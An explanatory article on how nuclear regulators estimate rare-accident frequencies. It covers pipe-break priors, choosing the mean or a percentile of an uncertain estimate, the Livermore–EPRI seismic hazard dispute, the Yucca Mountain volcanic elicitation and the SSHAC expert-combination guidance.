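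However, the estimate is low almost entirely because of that factor, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the 3,362 reactor-years had included 50 leaks, or about 1.5 leaks per 100 reactor-years. If 1 leak in 4,000 leads to a break, the break frequency is about 4 in a million per reactor-year, close to the figure in the table. But 50 leaks are too few to show that the probability is as low as 1 in 4,000. If none of the 50 led to a break, the Jeffreys method for proportions gives a probability of 0.5/51, or about 1 in 100. Multiplying that by the leak frequency gives 1.5 in 10,000, the same estimate as counting breaks directly. Leak counts alone therefore don't lower the estimate. They help only when analysts can say, from fracture calculations or experience with other pipes, that a leak is very unlikely to become a break.

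The method also assumes that pipes leak before they break, but the pipe at Surry broke without leaking first. The NRC gives two more counterexamples, pipes at Hamaoka in Japan and Brunsbüttel in Germany that failed when hydrogen burned inside them. Unreported leaks make the estimated leak frequency too low, which makes the estimated break frequency too low as well.

The probability that a precursor leads to a break can depend on expert judgement even when the precursor rate is based on decades of new data. *Reexamination of NUREG-1829 Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequency Estimates* (Sallaberry, Brust and colleagues, 2025) updated the precursor rates with experience up to 2024, but calculated this probability by dividing break frequencies that experts had estimated earlier by earlier precursor rates.

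The NRC also uses the word "precursor" for events that bring a whole plant closer to core damage, such as the failure of a safety system. Its Accident Sequence Precursor Program estimates how likely core damage was, given what had already gone wrong. Hunter (2025), in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, says that staff selected 24 of the year's 165 event reports for analysis. Here too, the event is observed, and a model is used to estimate the probability that it would have led to an accident.

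### Simulating breaks that nobody has seen

Probabilistic fracture mechanics estimates how often a pipe will break by simulating many pipes, so it does not need a record of failures. For each simulated pipe, the computer draws values for inputs such as the size of an initial crack, the strength of the material and the stress left by welding. It then calculates how the crack grows over the life of the plant and whether an inspection or a leak alarm reveals it in time. The share of simulated pipes that break gives a probability, which analysts convert into an annual frequency.

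The main advantage of a simulation is that it can project into the future. The operating record contains few 60-year-old pipes, but a computer can simulate 60 years of aging as easily as 20. It can also simulate what would happen if plants changed their water chemistry or inspected their welds more often.

Simulations can have the zero-event problem too. When Sallaberry and colleagues simulated a weld on one of the largest pipes in a pressurised-water reactor, none of the runs produced a break, so they could calculate only an upper bound for the frequency. With no breaks in N runs, the 95 per cent upper bound on the probability of a break is about 3/N. A hundred thousand simulated 60-year lifetimes without a break would give an upper bound for that weld of about 5 in 10 million per year.

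Analysts can lower this bound by running the program for longer, which is much easier than waiting for more reactor-years. But extra runs reduce only the random error in the simulation. They cannot correct a wrong crack-growth rate or weld stress, or add a kind of corrosion that the programmers left out. Such errors help explain why the fracture calculations described in the first section could differ by a factor of 100,000, even though each follows from its inputs by ordinary physics.

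### How much the prior matters

Eide and colleagues had to choose between the experts' estimate and the operating record for small pipe breaks at pressurised-water reactors. The experts' distribution had a mean of 2 in 1,000 per year of operation. The record from 1988 to 2007, read as containing no such breaks, gave 4.2 in 10,000. The experts had deliberately set their estimate above the record because a form of corrosion cracking had recently begun to appear in these plants.

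Eide and colleagues used the experts' distribution as a prior. They fitted a gamma distribution with shape 0.382 and rate 195.2 years, so the experts' opinion counted as much as about 195 reactor-years of operation. They then added the 252 reactor-years from 2004 to 2007, during which no break occurred. They left out earlier years because the experts already knew about them, so adding them would have counted the same evidence twice. The new mean was 0.382/(195.2 + 252.1), or 8.5 in 10,000 per reactor-year, less than half the experts' original figure.

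The same four years would hardly affect the estimate for large breaks. The fitted distribution has a shape of 0.295 and a rate of about 109,000 reactor-years, which gives a mean of 2.7 in a million per reactor-year. Adding 252 reactor-years without a break lowers the mean by about 0.2 per cent. The prior has more than thirty times the weight of the record of 3,362 reactor-years, although no fleet has run for anywhere near 109,000 reactor-years.

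A prior this strong also limits how much a break can raise the estimate. If a large pipe had broken during those four years, the formula would have raised the mean to only about 1 in 84,000 per year. It would have been more reasonable to conclude that the prior was wrong, but Bayesian updating can't lead to that conclusion by itself, because it assumes the prior fairly summarizes what people knew beforehand.

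### Borrowing experience from other plants

Analysts can also get more data by pooling the records of different plants, industries or countries. WASH-1400 had to look beyond the nuclear industry, which in 1975 had less than 200 years of reactor experience. Half an event in 200 years is a frequency of 2.5 per 1,000 years. The study looked at naval reactors, experimental reactors and British military data, but based its break frequencies on oil and gas pipelines, which had the most complete records, and adjusted for the length of pipe. This approach assumes that, metre for metre, a pipeline across open country is a reasonable guide to a pipe inside a reactor building.

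The borrowed pipeline records still influenced an NRC estimate in 1999. Poloski and colleagues based their small-break estimate on the one in WASH-1400 and updated it to account for the years since then, in which no more breaks had occurred.

For boiling-water reactors, Poloski and colleagues used only American experience, which came to 710 reactor-years. The Jeffreys estimate from a record of that length without a break is 7 breaks per 10,000 reactor-years, nearly five times the estimate for pressurised-water reactors. The difference comes from how many plants they were willing to pool, so it isn't evidence that either type has better pipes. Adding years without a break lowers the estimate, but it helps only if the additional plants are comparable. If foreign plants use more resistant steel or inspect their welds more often, including their years without a break makes American pipes look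 safer than they are.

When events are common enough, analysts can measure the differences between plants. Johnson and Ma do this with empirical Bayes, a method from the *Handbook of Parameter Estimation*. It assumes that each plant has its own frequency and that these frequencies follow a gamma distribution across the industry. The analyst finds the values of the distribution's parameters, α and β, that best fit the spread of events among the plants. The fitted distribution gives an industry average and a range for plant-to-plant differences, and it can serve as the prior for a single plant.

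Idaho National Laboratory updates these initiating-event rates every year, according to its *Reactor Operational Experience Results and Databases*. The edition by Johnson and Ma sorts events into sixteen categories and records 41 events for 2022, 34 of them ordinary plant trips. None of the categories covers a large pipe break. Some rarer events happen too few times to estimate a stable difference between plants. For these, Johnson and Ma assume that all plants have the same frequency and use the Jeffreys prior. They therefore rely most on this assumption when they have the least data to test it.

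## Which number from an uncertain estimate is compared with the limit?

A Bayesian estimate is a probability distribution, so regulators have to choose a single value from it to compare with the limit. That choice can decide whether a plant passes. For example, the Jeffreys estimate for pipe breaks in the previous section has a mean of 1.5 in 10,000 per reactor-year and a median of about 0.7 in 10,000. If the limit for such breaks were 1 in 10,000, the plants would pass on the median and fail on the mean.

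The NRC compares the mean with the limit. In Regulatory Guide 1.174, it explains that the mean is the right value for the initial comparison because of how it developed its criteria. To estimate the mean, the analyst gives each uncertain input, such as a break frequency or a pump's failure probability, its own distribution. A computer draws a value for every input, calculates the core damage frequency (CDF), and repeats this many times. The average of the results is the mean CDF.

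These draws must account for inputs that share the same uncertainty. Suppose core damage requires two identical pumps to fail, and each fails with the same unknown probability p. For any given p, the chance that both fail is p². The mean of p² equals the square of the mean of p plus the variance of p, so it is larger than the square of the mean. If p has a lognormal distribution with an error factor of 10, the mean of p² is seven times the square of the mean, so an analyst who draws a separate value of p for each pump will underestimate the risk by a factor of seven. The NRC calls this link between inputs the "state-of-knowledge correlation". Plant owners may ignore it only if they can show that it does not affect the decision, for example because few of the important accident sequences use the same input twice.

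Means are also convenient because the mean CDF from fires plus the mean CDF from floods is the mean CDF from both. Percentiles don't generally add in this way. Suppose fires and floods each have a 4 per cent chance of contributing 1 in 1,000 to the CDF and otherwise contribute nothing. The 95th percentile of each contribution is zero. But if the two are independent, there is nearly an 8 per cent chance that at least one of them contributes 1 in 1,000, so the 95th percentile of the total is 1 in 1,000. Adding means has a weakness too, because analysts model some hazards more pessimistically than others. The NRC therefore expects owners to understand the basis for each contribution before they rely on the total.

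### How uncertainty raises the mean

PRA analysts often give a frequency a lognormal distribution, which means that its logarithm follows the normal bell curve. The median and the error factor then determine everything else:

σ = ln(error factor) / 1.645

mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm. The number 1.645 appears because 95 per cent of a normal distribution lies below the point 1.645 standard deviations above its mean.

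Suppose the median CDF is 1 per 100,000 reactor-years and the limit is 10 per 100,000. The table shows what happens as the uncertainty grows, with frequencies given per 100,000 reactor-years.

| Error factor | σ | Median | Mean | 95th percentile | Chance that the true frequency is above the limit | Share of the mean that comes from the top 5 per cent of the distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
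| 10 | 1.40 | 1 | 2.7 | 10 | 5% | 40% |
| 30 | 2.07 | 1 | 8.5 | 30 | 13% | 66% |
| 100 | 2.80 | 1 | 50 | 100 | 21% | 88% |

The median is a tenth of the limit in every row. The mean is below the limit with an error factor of 10, just below it with 30, and five times the limit with 100. It reaches the limit at an error factor of about 34, which is well within the range of real disputes. If two experts' estimates differ by a factor of 1,000 and an analyst treats them as the 5th and 95th percentiles of a lognormal distribution, the error factor is the square root of 1,000, or about 32.

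In the bottom row, the plant fails on its mean frequency, although there is a 79 per cent chance that its true frequency is below the limit. A small chance of a very high frequency raises the mean. Nearly nine-tenths of the mean comes from the top twentieth of the distribution, which is also the part analysts know least about.

If a lognormal estimate is uncertain enough, its mean exceeds its 95th percentile. The mean is e^(σ²/2) times the median and the 95th percentile is e^(1.645σ) times the median, so the mean is larger when σ is above 2 × 1.645, or 3.29, which corresponds to an error factor of about 224. Above that point, a regulator who switched from the mean to the 95th percentile to be more cautious would be comparing a smaller number with the limit.

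These results assume that the median stays fixed as the distribution widens. They also give analysts a reason to understate their uncertainty, because reporting an error factor of 10 instead of 100 lowers the mean by a factor of 19 for the same median. Ake, an NRC seismic specialist, warns that a hazard study may produce a biased mean if it fails to capture the uncertainty in its inputs.

### The case for the mean

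The main argument for the mean comes from comparing the cost of a safety measure with the harm it prevents. Suppose a measure costs C per reactor-year and would completely prevent an accident that causes a loss of L. If the regulator knew the frequency λ, the expected loss without the measure would be λL per reactor-year, and the measure would be worthwhile if λL were greater than C. If λ is uncertain, the regulator averages the loss over its distribution p(λ):

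expected loss = ∫ λ × L × p(λ) dλ = L × mean of λ

L can come outside the integral because it is the same for every value of λ. The measure is therefore worthwhile when

mean of λ > C / L

The spread of the distribution does not affect the decision. For example, suppose an accident would cost $10 billion and the measure costs $200,000 a year, so the threshold is 2 in 100,000 per year. One analyst is certain that the frequency is 5 in 100,000. Another thinks that 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 million are equally likely, which gives almost exactly the same mean. Both should adopt the measure and be willing to pay up to about $500,000 a year for it.

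For rare accidents, the mean frequency is also very close to the probability of an accident in the coming year, however uncertain the frequency is. The median and the 95th percentile do not give this probability. The NRC's health objectives limit the annual risk of death for a person living near the plant, so the mean is the natural value to compare with them.

### When the spread matters after all

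The derivation assumes that harm grows in proportion to frequency. One reason to doubt this is that many people consider one accident that kills 1,000 people worse than 1,000 accidents that kill one person each. If the extra weight they give to a large accident depends only on its size, the regulator can use a larger L. This lowers the threshold C/L, but the mean is still the right value to compare with it.

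The spread matters when the harm also depends on how many accidents occur. A second core-damage accident might, for example, lead a country to close all its reactors. Suppose each accident causes a loss of L and each pair of accidents causes an additional loss of K. Over T reactor-years, the expected loss is:

L × T × (mean of λ) + K × (T²/2) × (mean of λ²)

The mean of λ² is the square of the mean of λ plus the variance of λ, as in the example of the two pumps. If two distributions have the same mean, the one with the larger variance therefore gives the larger expected loss.

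This is especially important when one mistaken estimate applies to a whole fleet. Consider 100 reactors that run for 40 years, or 4,000 reactor-years in total, with a mean CDF of 5 in 100,000. The table compares two invented cases:

| | Every reactor is known to have a CDF of 5 in 100,000 | A 5% chance that every reactor has a CDF of 1 in 1,000, otherwise no risk |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of accidents | 0.2 | 0.2 |
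| Chance of at least one | 18% | 4.9% |
| Chance of at least two | 1.8% | 4.5% |
| Chance of at least four | 0.006% | 2.8% |

The expected number of accidents is the same in both cases, but four or more accidents are about 500 times as likely in the second. If each reactor had a separate 5 per cent chance of being dangerous, about five would be dangerous, and the accident totals would be much closer to those in the first case. The NRC's CDF criterion applies to one reactor at a time, so it does not distinguish between these fleets. But plants often use the same estimates for rare events such as large pipe breaks, so an error in one estimate would affect many plants at once.

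The derivation also assumes that the regulator must decide now. Suppose a one-off repair costs $15 million and would prevent the $10 billion accident for the plant's remaining 40 years. With a mean frequency of 5 in 100,000 per year, the repair prevents an expected loss of $20 million, so the net gain is $5 million. If the frequency is certain, waiting a year only reduces this gain.

Now suppose the frequency is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10 million, and a year of research would show which. If it is 1 in 10,000, repairing the plant a year later still gains $24 million. If it is 1 in 10 million, the owner saves the cost of the repair. The average gain from waiting is about $12 million, more than twice the gain from acting at once, even after allowing for the risk of an accident during the year. A regulator who used only the mean would have ordered the repair too early.

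Waiting for the research helps only if its results can distinguish between the two frequencies. Another year of operation without a large pipe break would provide almost no evidence about which frequency is right.

### The seismologists' dispute

In 2005, seismologists argued over the same choice in the journal *Earthquake Spectra*. A seismic hazard study estimates how often the shaking at a site will exceed a given strength. Experts disagree about, for example, where the faults are and how shaking weakens with distance, so analysts build a logic tree that branches at each disputed point, and they give each branch a weight. Each path through the tree produces its own estimate. Engineers designing a nuclear plant then have to choose a single value from these results.

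Norman Abrahamson and Julian Bommer argued for using a percentile rather than the mean. Estimates diverge most at the very low frequencies that matter to nuclear plants, where a few extreme branches with little weight can determine the mean. Using the mean also makes the degree of caution depend on how widely the estimates are spread. In the lognormal table, the mean lies at about the 76th percentile when the error factor is 10 and at the 92nd when it is 100. A regulator who chooses a fixed percentile, such as the 84th, decides openly how cautious to be and applies the same level of caution to every site.

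McGuire, Cornell and Toro (2005) replied in *The Case for Using Mean Seismic Hazard* that the mean is always preferable when a decision requires a single value. They argued that using the mean fits modern interpretations of probability and the precedents set by safety goals and cost-benefit analysis. Roger Musson also opposed percentiles in his reply, *Against Fractiles*.

Another argument for the mean is that percentiles depend on how analysts divide uncertainty between randomness and lack of knowledge. A National Academies panel gives the example of a site in the eastern United States, where analysts can treat earthquakes as striking at random across a region or model faults whose number, position and size are unknown. Because so little is known about the faults, both models give about the same mean hazard. But the fault model attributes much more of the uncertainty to lack of knowledge,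 so its percentiles are further apart. The site's owner could therefore change the 84th percentile by switching models, without any new evidence about earthquakes.

Much of the disagreement depends on what the weights mean. If a weight of 0.1 means a 10 per cent probability that a branch is correct, the mean hazard is the annual probability of strong shaking, and the expected-loss argument applies. The mean hazard has no such meaning if the weights only express how much the analysts like each model. Zanetti (2023), in *Confidence in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, argues against using precise probabilities for scientific uncertainty and proposes that scientists instead state how confident they are in a set of probabilities.

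Doubts about the weights count against percentiles as well, since analysts need the weights to calculate them. Percentiles do ignore small errors in the weight of an extreme branch, but only up to a point. Suppose one branch gives a frequency of 1 in 100 and all the others give 1 in a million:

| Weight of the extreme branch | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
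| 4% | 4 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| 6% | 6 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |

The mean rises steadily with the weight given to the possibility that the site is very dangerous. The 95th percentile does not change between weights of 1 and 4 per cent, then becomes 10,000 times larger between 4 and 6 per cent. A regulator using that percentile would ignore a 4 per cent chance that the site is very dangerous. For a safety decision, this seems worse than the mean's sensitivity to extreme branches, which at least leads the regulator to examine them.

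The 2005 exchange did not end the dispute. Marzocchi, Taroni and Selva later wrote that practitioners still interpret logic trees in two "irreconcilable" ways.

### Checking whether another assumption would change the decision

A mean covers only the uncertainties that analysts have turned into probabilities. The NRC distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty. Parameter uncertainty concerns the values of inputs such as failure rates, and the NRC considers the mean adequate for dealing with it. Model uncertainty concerns how to represent something, such as how operators behave in an emergency. Analysts sometimes weight competing models, as they do for earthquakes, but more often they choose one and assume it is right. Completeness uncertainty concerns what the PRA leaves out. For example, nobody can yet calculate how much a badly run organisation adds to a plant's risk.

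The NRC therefore adds a sensitivity test. An owner who requests a change to a plant should look for reasonable alternative assumptions that would make the result less acceptable, then recalculate the risk under each one or explain why that alternative does not apply. Under these alternatives, the request should generally stay within the same range of the NRC's criteria. The search does not have to be exhaustive. An alternative is reasonable if the technical community broadly accepts it and its technical basis is at least as sound as that of the owner's assumption.

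*Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (NUREG-1855; Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) turns this into a procedure with separate stages for completeness, parameter and model uncertainty. In the model stage, the analyst lists the assumptions that matter to the request and identifies the "key" ones, which could change the decision. How the analyst tests an assumption depends on whether it affects one event in the PRA, several events, or the structure of the model. Because the NRC's criteria for plant changes use both the total CDF and the increase in CDF, the analyst has to check the two together.

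For example, the second section's request to test an injection system less often moved from the most lenient range to the middle one when the assumed pipe-break frequency rose from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year. The break frequency is therefore a key assumption if the higher estimate is a reasonable alternative.

Drouin and colleagues' procedure allows an owner in this position to refine the analysis, change the request, add compensating safety measures or monitor the equipment more closely. The NRC also suggests designing a change so that the main uncertainties don't affect the decision. For instance, the owner could keep testing the injection system at the old interval and relax the testing of equipment that isn't used after a pipe break.

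The definition of a reasonable alternative can keep a minority view out of the sensitivity test, but the mean can still reflect that view if the analyst includes it in the distribution. Suppose one specialist in ten supports the higher break frequency. The owner might leave it out of the test, arguing that the technical community does not broadly accept it. If an analyst gives that view a weight of 10 per cent, the mean break frequency rises to 1.9 in 10,000. The increase in CDF is 0.009 times that frequency, or 1.7 in a million, which is enough to move the request into the middle range.

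The test also does not resolve disagreements between experts. If two well-supported estimates differ by a factor of a thousand, the test will often show that the decision depends on which is right. The NRC then has to decide on other grounds, such as defence in depth and safety margins.

### Ten volcanologists and one cut-off

A dispute over a planned nuclear waste repository shows how much can depend on the choice of statistic. The US Department of Energy wanted to bury high-level waste under Yucca Mountain, in a part of Nevada with several young volcanoes. Magma can rise through the crust in thin sheets called dikes, and a dike that cut through the repository could release radioactive material. Federal rules later required the department to leave out of its safety assessment any event with less than 1 chance in 100 million of occurring per year, or about 1 in 10,000 over 10,000 years.

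*Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (Coppersmith and Perman, 1996) reports how ten experts estimated the frequency. The experts attended workshops and field trips together, but each built a separate model. The results below are per billion years, so the cut-off is 10.

| Expert | Mean | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| George Thompson | 33 | 7.2 to 74 |
| William Hackett | 30 | 5.6 to 78 |
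| Michael Sheridan | 18 | 2.9 to 47 |
| Richard Fisher | 18 | 3.4 to 41 |
| Richard Carlson | 14 | 1.0 to 45 |
| Bruce Crowe | 11 | 0.74 to 35 |
| Mel Kuntz | 9.9 | 0.32 to 31 |
| George Walker | 5.8 | 0.97 to 15 |
| Alexander McBirney | 4.3 | 0.69 to 18 |
| Wendell Duffield | 1.6 | 0.087 to 4.3 |
| All ten combined, with equal weights | 15 | 0.54 to 49 |

Six means are above the cut-off and four are below it. The combined mean is 1.5 in 100 million per year, or about one intrusion in 67 million years, so the department could not dismiss the volcanoes as too unlikely if it used the mean. It could have dismissed them if it had used the 5th percentile. Even the mean exceeds the cut-off by only a small margin, and without Thompson's and Hackett's estimates it falls to 1.03 in 100 million per year, barely above the cut-off.

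Most of the uncertainty was within the individual experts' estimates rather than between them. For nine of the ten, the cut-off lies inside the expert's own 90 per cent range. Only Duffield's range is entirely below it, because he relied heavily on the most recent eruptions and expected future ones to stay in Crater Flat, a volcanic area next to the mountain. Coppersmith and Perman attribute about a third of the total variance to differences between experts and the rest to uncertainty that the individual experts expressed. The largest part of that uncertainty came from the difficulty of estimating a rate from so few past eruptions.

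The analysts tested whether another panel would have reached a different answer by simulating 1,000 new panels, each made up of ten experts drawn at random from the original ten, with repeats allowed. The mean and the 95th percentile changed relatively little. The 5th percentile varied more because the lowest estimates depended on details such as where an expert drew the boundary of a volcanic zone. The mean's stability is a reason to use it, but the simulation can't show what experts with very different views would have said. Some geologists outside the study argued for frequencies as high as 1 in a million per year, a hundred times the cut-off.

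One modelling choice could have reversed the result, and the decision depended on it more than on almost any single expert. The main calculation treated an eruption as a dike with a length and a direction, so a dike that started outside the repository could still reach it. When the analysts treated eruptions as points instead, the mean fell to 5.7 in a billion, below the cut-off. Ignoring a dike's length is hard to defend physically, so the point model would probably not count as a reasonable alternative under the NRC's test.

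An estimate above the cut-off meant that the department had to consider what a volcanic intrusion would do, unless including it would make no significant difference to the results. It did not mean that the repository had failed. In *Aspects of Igneous Activity Significant to a Repository at Yucca Mountain, Nevada*, Cline, Perry and Krier describe how researchers studied old volcanoes in the region to work out what would happen if magma entered the repository or erupted through it. They put the mean at 1.7 in 100 million. This figure comes from the same 1996 study but is slightly higher, probably because the planned layout of the repository had changed.

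Regulators also had to choose between the mean and the median for the repository's radiation limit. According to Hansen, Brooks and colleagues, the rules required the mean dose to a highly exposed person living nearby to be below 15 millirem a year for the first 10,000 years. After a court ruled against stopping at 10,000 years, the Environmental Protection Agency proposed in 2005 to add a limit of 350 millirem for the period up to a million years, according to the Federal Register (2009). The agency wanted to compare this later limit with the median dose, which would have given little weight to unlikely scenarios with very high doses. The final standard, issued in 2008, lowered the later limit to 100 millirem and used the mean for both periods.

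New evidence about the volcanoes then raised the mean slightly and lowered the median slightly, so the mean stayed above the cut-off. A magnetic survey in 1999 had suggested that more volcanoes might be buried near the mountain than the experts had assumed, so the department began a new elicitation in 2004. Researchers drilled into the suspected volcanoes and found that most of the rock was more than five million years old, too old to count as part of the recent activity. *The impact of new data on an expert elicitation*, a 2008 conference abstract, gives the new 90 per cent range as about 6 in 10 billion to 1 in 10 million per year. The upper end was about twice as high as before because the experts considered a wider range of models. The NRC suspended its licensing proceeding in 2011 without deciding whether the department could build the repository.

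## How are disagreeing experts combined into one estimate?

In the Yucca Mountain study, the analysts gave each of the ten volcanologists' estimates equal weight. They could also have given some experts more weight or used a different formula to combine the estimates. These choices proved important in the 1980s, when two large studies estimated the earthquake hazard at the same American nuclear plants and reached very different results.

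### Two studies of the same plants

In 1982 the US Geological Survey advised the NRC to assess how likely large earthquakes were along the eastern seaboard. The Survey had reconsidered whether an earthquake like the one that struck Charleston, South Carolina, in 1886 could happen elsewhere along the coast. *Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine Nuclear Power Plant Sites* (Sobel, 1994) describes the two studies that followed. The NRC paid Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to estimate the hazard at all 69 plant sites east of the Rocky Mountains. A group of utilities paid the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) to do the same for 56 of them.

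Livermore asked 11 seismicity experts to estimate where and how often earthquakes start, and five ground-motion experts to estimate how strongly an earthquake shakes a distant site. It then calculated the hazard for each of the 55 pairs of one seismicity expert and one ground-motion expert. EPRI divided its seismicity experts into six teams and used only three ground-motion models, which its own analysts weighted.

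The two studies ranked the sites in about the same order, but Livermore's mean frequencies were consistently higher, in some cases by orders of magnitude. *An Interim Recommendation for DOE Use of the LLNL and EPRI Hazard Curves* (Cornell, 1991) compared about 70 sites and found that the medians were quite similar but the stated uncertainties were quite different. The Department of Energy (DOE) put the typical difference between the medians at a factor of 1.2, though some sites differed by more. A National Research Council panel looked at three of those sites and found Livermore's median well above EPRI's at two.

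The means differed more because wide uncertainty raises the mean, as the previous section showed. Livermore's distributions were close to lognormal, and their means were generally above the 85th percentile. In a lognormal distribution, a mean that high requires an error factor of at least 30 and is at least 8.5 times the median.

Expert 5, one of Livermore's five ground-motion experts, could dominate the upper percentiles. In a hypothetical case, suppose four experts' models imply strong shaking at a site once in 100,000 years, and the fifth's implies it once in 1,000 years. The mean of the five frequencies is about 2 in 10,000 per year, and the fifth expert accounts for 96 per cent of it. Removing that expert lowers the mean to 1 in 100,000 per year but leaves the median unchanged at 1 in 100,000.

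DOE's *Guidelines for Use of Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Curves at Department of Energy Sites* (1992) recommended using the medians of the Livermore and EPRI studies instead of their means, and leaving expert 5 out of Livermore's. This gave DOE's engineers a stable number, but an expert's influence on the mean isn't evidence that the expert is wrong. DOE also acknowledged that EPRI might have understated the uncertainty about ground motion by using so few models.

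### What Livermore changed

In 1987, Livermore compared the studies and found that they used different ground-motion models and different minimum earthquake sizes, and that only Livermore's study corrected for local conditions such as soil. The National Research Council panel pointed out that this explained why the results differed but not why competent analysts had chosen such different inputs. Later work at Livermore traced the gap between the results to how analysts had questioned the experts.

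The most instructive problem concerned a standard formula for how often earthquakes of each size occur:

log N = a − bm

Here N is the number of earthquakes per year, m is the magnitude, and the logarithm is to base 10. In the 1980s Livermore sent its seismicity experts questionnaires asking for a and b in each zone and the uncertainty in both values. According to Sobel, this produced very wide uncertainty about large earthquakes.

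Suppose an expert's best estimates are a = 3 and b = 1, which imply a magnitude 4 earthquake every 10 years and a magnitude 7 every 10,000 years. If b could be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.2 while a stays at 3, the frequency of magnitude 7 earthquakes ranges from 1 in 400 to 1 in 250,000 per year, a factor of about 630. But most of that range conflicts with the record of small earthquakes, whose frequency is much better known. If a is adjusted so that each value of b still gives one magnitude 4 earthquake every 10 years, the range narrows to between 1 in 2,500 and 1 in 40,000 per year, a factor of about 16.

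In 1992 and 1993 Livermore questioned its experts again. It interviewed the seismicity experts individually and showed them the curves their earlier answers implied and curves based on recorded earthquakes. It then asked them directly for the frequencies of earthquakes at two magnitudes, one small and one large. Every seismicity expert's uncertainty fell substantially, although their best estimates hardly changed. The ground-motion experts met to discuss recent research before giving new estimates.

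The revision lowered the mean frequency of shaking at a fifth of the acceleration of gravity by a factor of 5 to 30, depending on the site. The new seismicity estimates alone lowered it by a factor of about 5, and the new ground-motion estimates by a factor of 1 to 10. The remaining differences from EPRI's estimates were small at most sites, but larger where earthquakes were rare or the plant stood on soil.

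Much of the dispute had therefore been about how uncertain the experts were, and a badly designed question had exaggerated that uncertainty. Both studies relied on the same short record of eastern earthquakes, so the agreement doesn't prove that the lower estimates were right.

### The SSHAC process

In 1993 the NRC, DOE and EPRI set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), a group of seven specialists. Its sponsors originally wanted it to reconcile the two studies, but it wrote guidance for future ones instead. In *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997) concluded that hazard studies differed mainly in their procedures rather than their earth science.

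The committee wanted a study to represent the range of interpretations that the informed technical community would consider supportable, and to weight each by its credibility. It did not expect experts to agree on a single correct interpretation. The informed community's views are those specialists would hold if they had all seen the same data and taken part in the same discussions as the people in the study.

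The committee separated three roles that experts often confuse. A proponent argues for a particular hypothesis. A resource expert knows a useful data set or method, like a geologist who has mapped a nearby fault. An evaluator weighs all the hypotheses, including those of rivals. The same person can take different roles at different times, but a proponent who never stops arguing for a favourite theory makes a poor evaluator, because their estimate leaves out the chance that the theory is wrong.

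The guidance offers four levels of study:

| Level | Who weighs the evidence | How they gather it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A technical integrator, who may be a person or a team | From published work and their own experience |
| 2 | The integrator | Also by contacting proponents and resource experts |
| 3 | The integrator | Also by bringing these experts together to debate |
| 4 | A panel of evaluators, led by a technical facilitator–integrator | Through workshops and formal interviews |

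The sponsor and project leader choose the level based on how important, complex and controversial an issue is and how much money they have. They can choose different levels for different issues. In an example from Budnitz and colleagues, engineers studying a large bridge in Illinois hold a Level 3 debate on geological traces of prehistoric earthquakes and handle everything else at Level 1.

At Level 4, proponents and resource experts present their evidence to the panel, whose members question them. Each panel member then gives a personal evaluation of the issue, with its uncertainty. Next, each estimates the distribution that would represent the informed community as a whole. The facilitator–integrator guides the discussion and combines the answers. The panel members share responsibility for the result but do not have to reach a consensus.

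Analysts record the competing interpretations in a logic tree, where the weight of a complete path is the product of the weights along it. For example, suppose evaluators give a 30 per cent weight to the view that a fault near the plant is active, and a 40 per cent weight to a model that predicts strong shaking:

| Fault | Shaking model | Weight | Frequency of damaging shaking per year (invented) |
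|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Strong | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Active | Weak | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Inactive | Strong | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Inactive | Weak | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | 1 in 100,000 |

The weighted mean is 1.7 in 10,000, and the path in the top row contributes about 70 per cent of it. Halving that path's weight would change the mean more than any change to the bottom row would.

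The committee strongly recommended participatory peer review for complex issues, especially to check the procedure. In this kind of review, the reviewers follow the study as it develops, so they can object to a badly run workshop while there is still time to hold another. If reviewers see only the finished report, the sponsor may have no money left to correct a serious mistake.

### Who decides how much an outlier counts?

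The committee hoped discussion would make equal weights fair. If equal weights would still misrepresent the community, the facilitator–integrator may use unequal ones or judge the overall distribution without fixed numerical weights. The study's sponsors wanted to prevent one outlier from determining the hazard, as expert 5 could at Livermore.

This gives the facilitator–integrator considerable power. In the earlier example with five ground-motion experts, cutting the fifth expert's weight from 20 to 2 per cent would lower the mean from 2 in 10,000 to 3 in 100,000. That could correct a distortion or suppress a warning, depending on the evidence. To limit this risk, the guidance calls for a result that the panel can endorse and for peer reviewers to watch the process.

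The National Research Council panel that reviewed the committee's work approved of the facilitator–integrator but doubted that experts could achieve the process's central aim of assessing what the whole informed community thinks. An evaluator asked for the community's view may just give a personal view with wider uncertainty. Even a perfect survey would capture only what specialists believe, and they can all be wrong.

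The panel also found the guidance on combining estimates hard to follow, and thought some of the statistics were more sophisticated than the data justified. It suggested that combining estimates by judgement might be at least as valid as using a formula. The full process was too expensive for most purposes. The committee had in mind sponsors who could spend a million dollars or more, and the panel considered simpler methods adequate for less critical facilities.

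### What analysts do now

Under the NRC's current guidance, *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018), the aim is to capture the "center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations". This wording avoids the need to guess what a hypothetical community would think, but someone still has to decide which interpretations are defensible.

The 1997 guidance concentrated on Level 4, but analysts have since gained extensive experience with Level 3, and the new guidelines reflect this. A Level 3 study includes three workshops. The first covers the important issues and the available data, the second covers alternative models, and the third gives the integrators feedback on their preliminary model. A peer review panel participates throughout. The NRC also provides guidance on cognitive bias, keeping logic trees to a manageable size, and deciding whether to replace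 or revise an old study.

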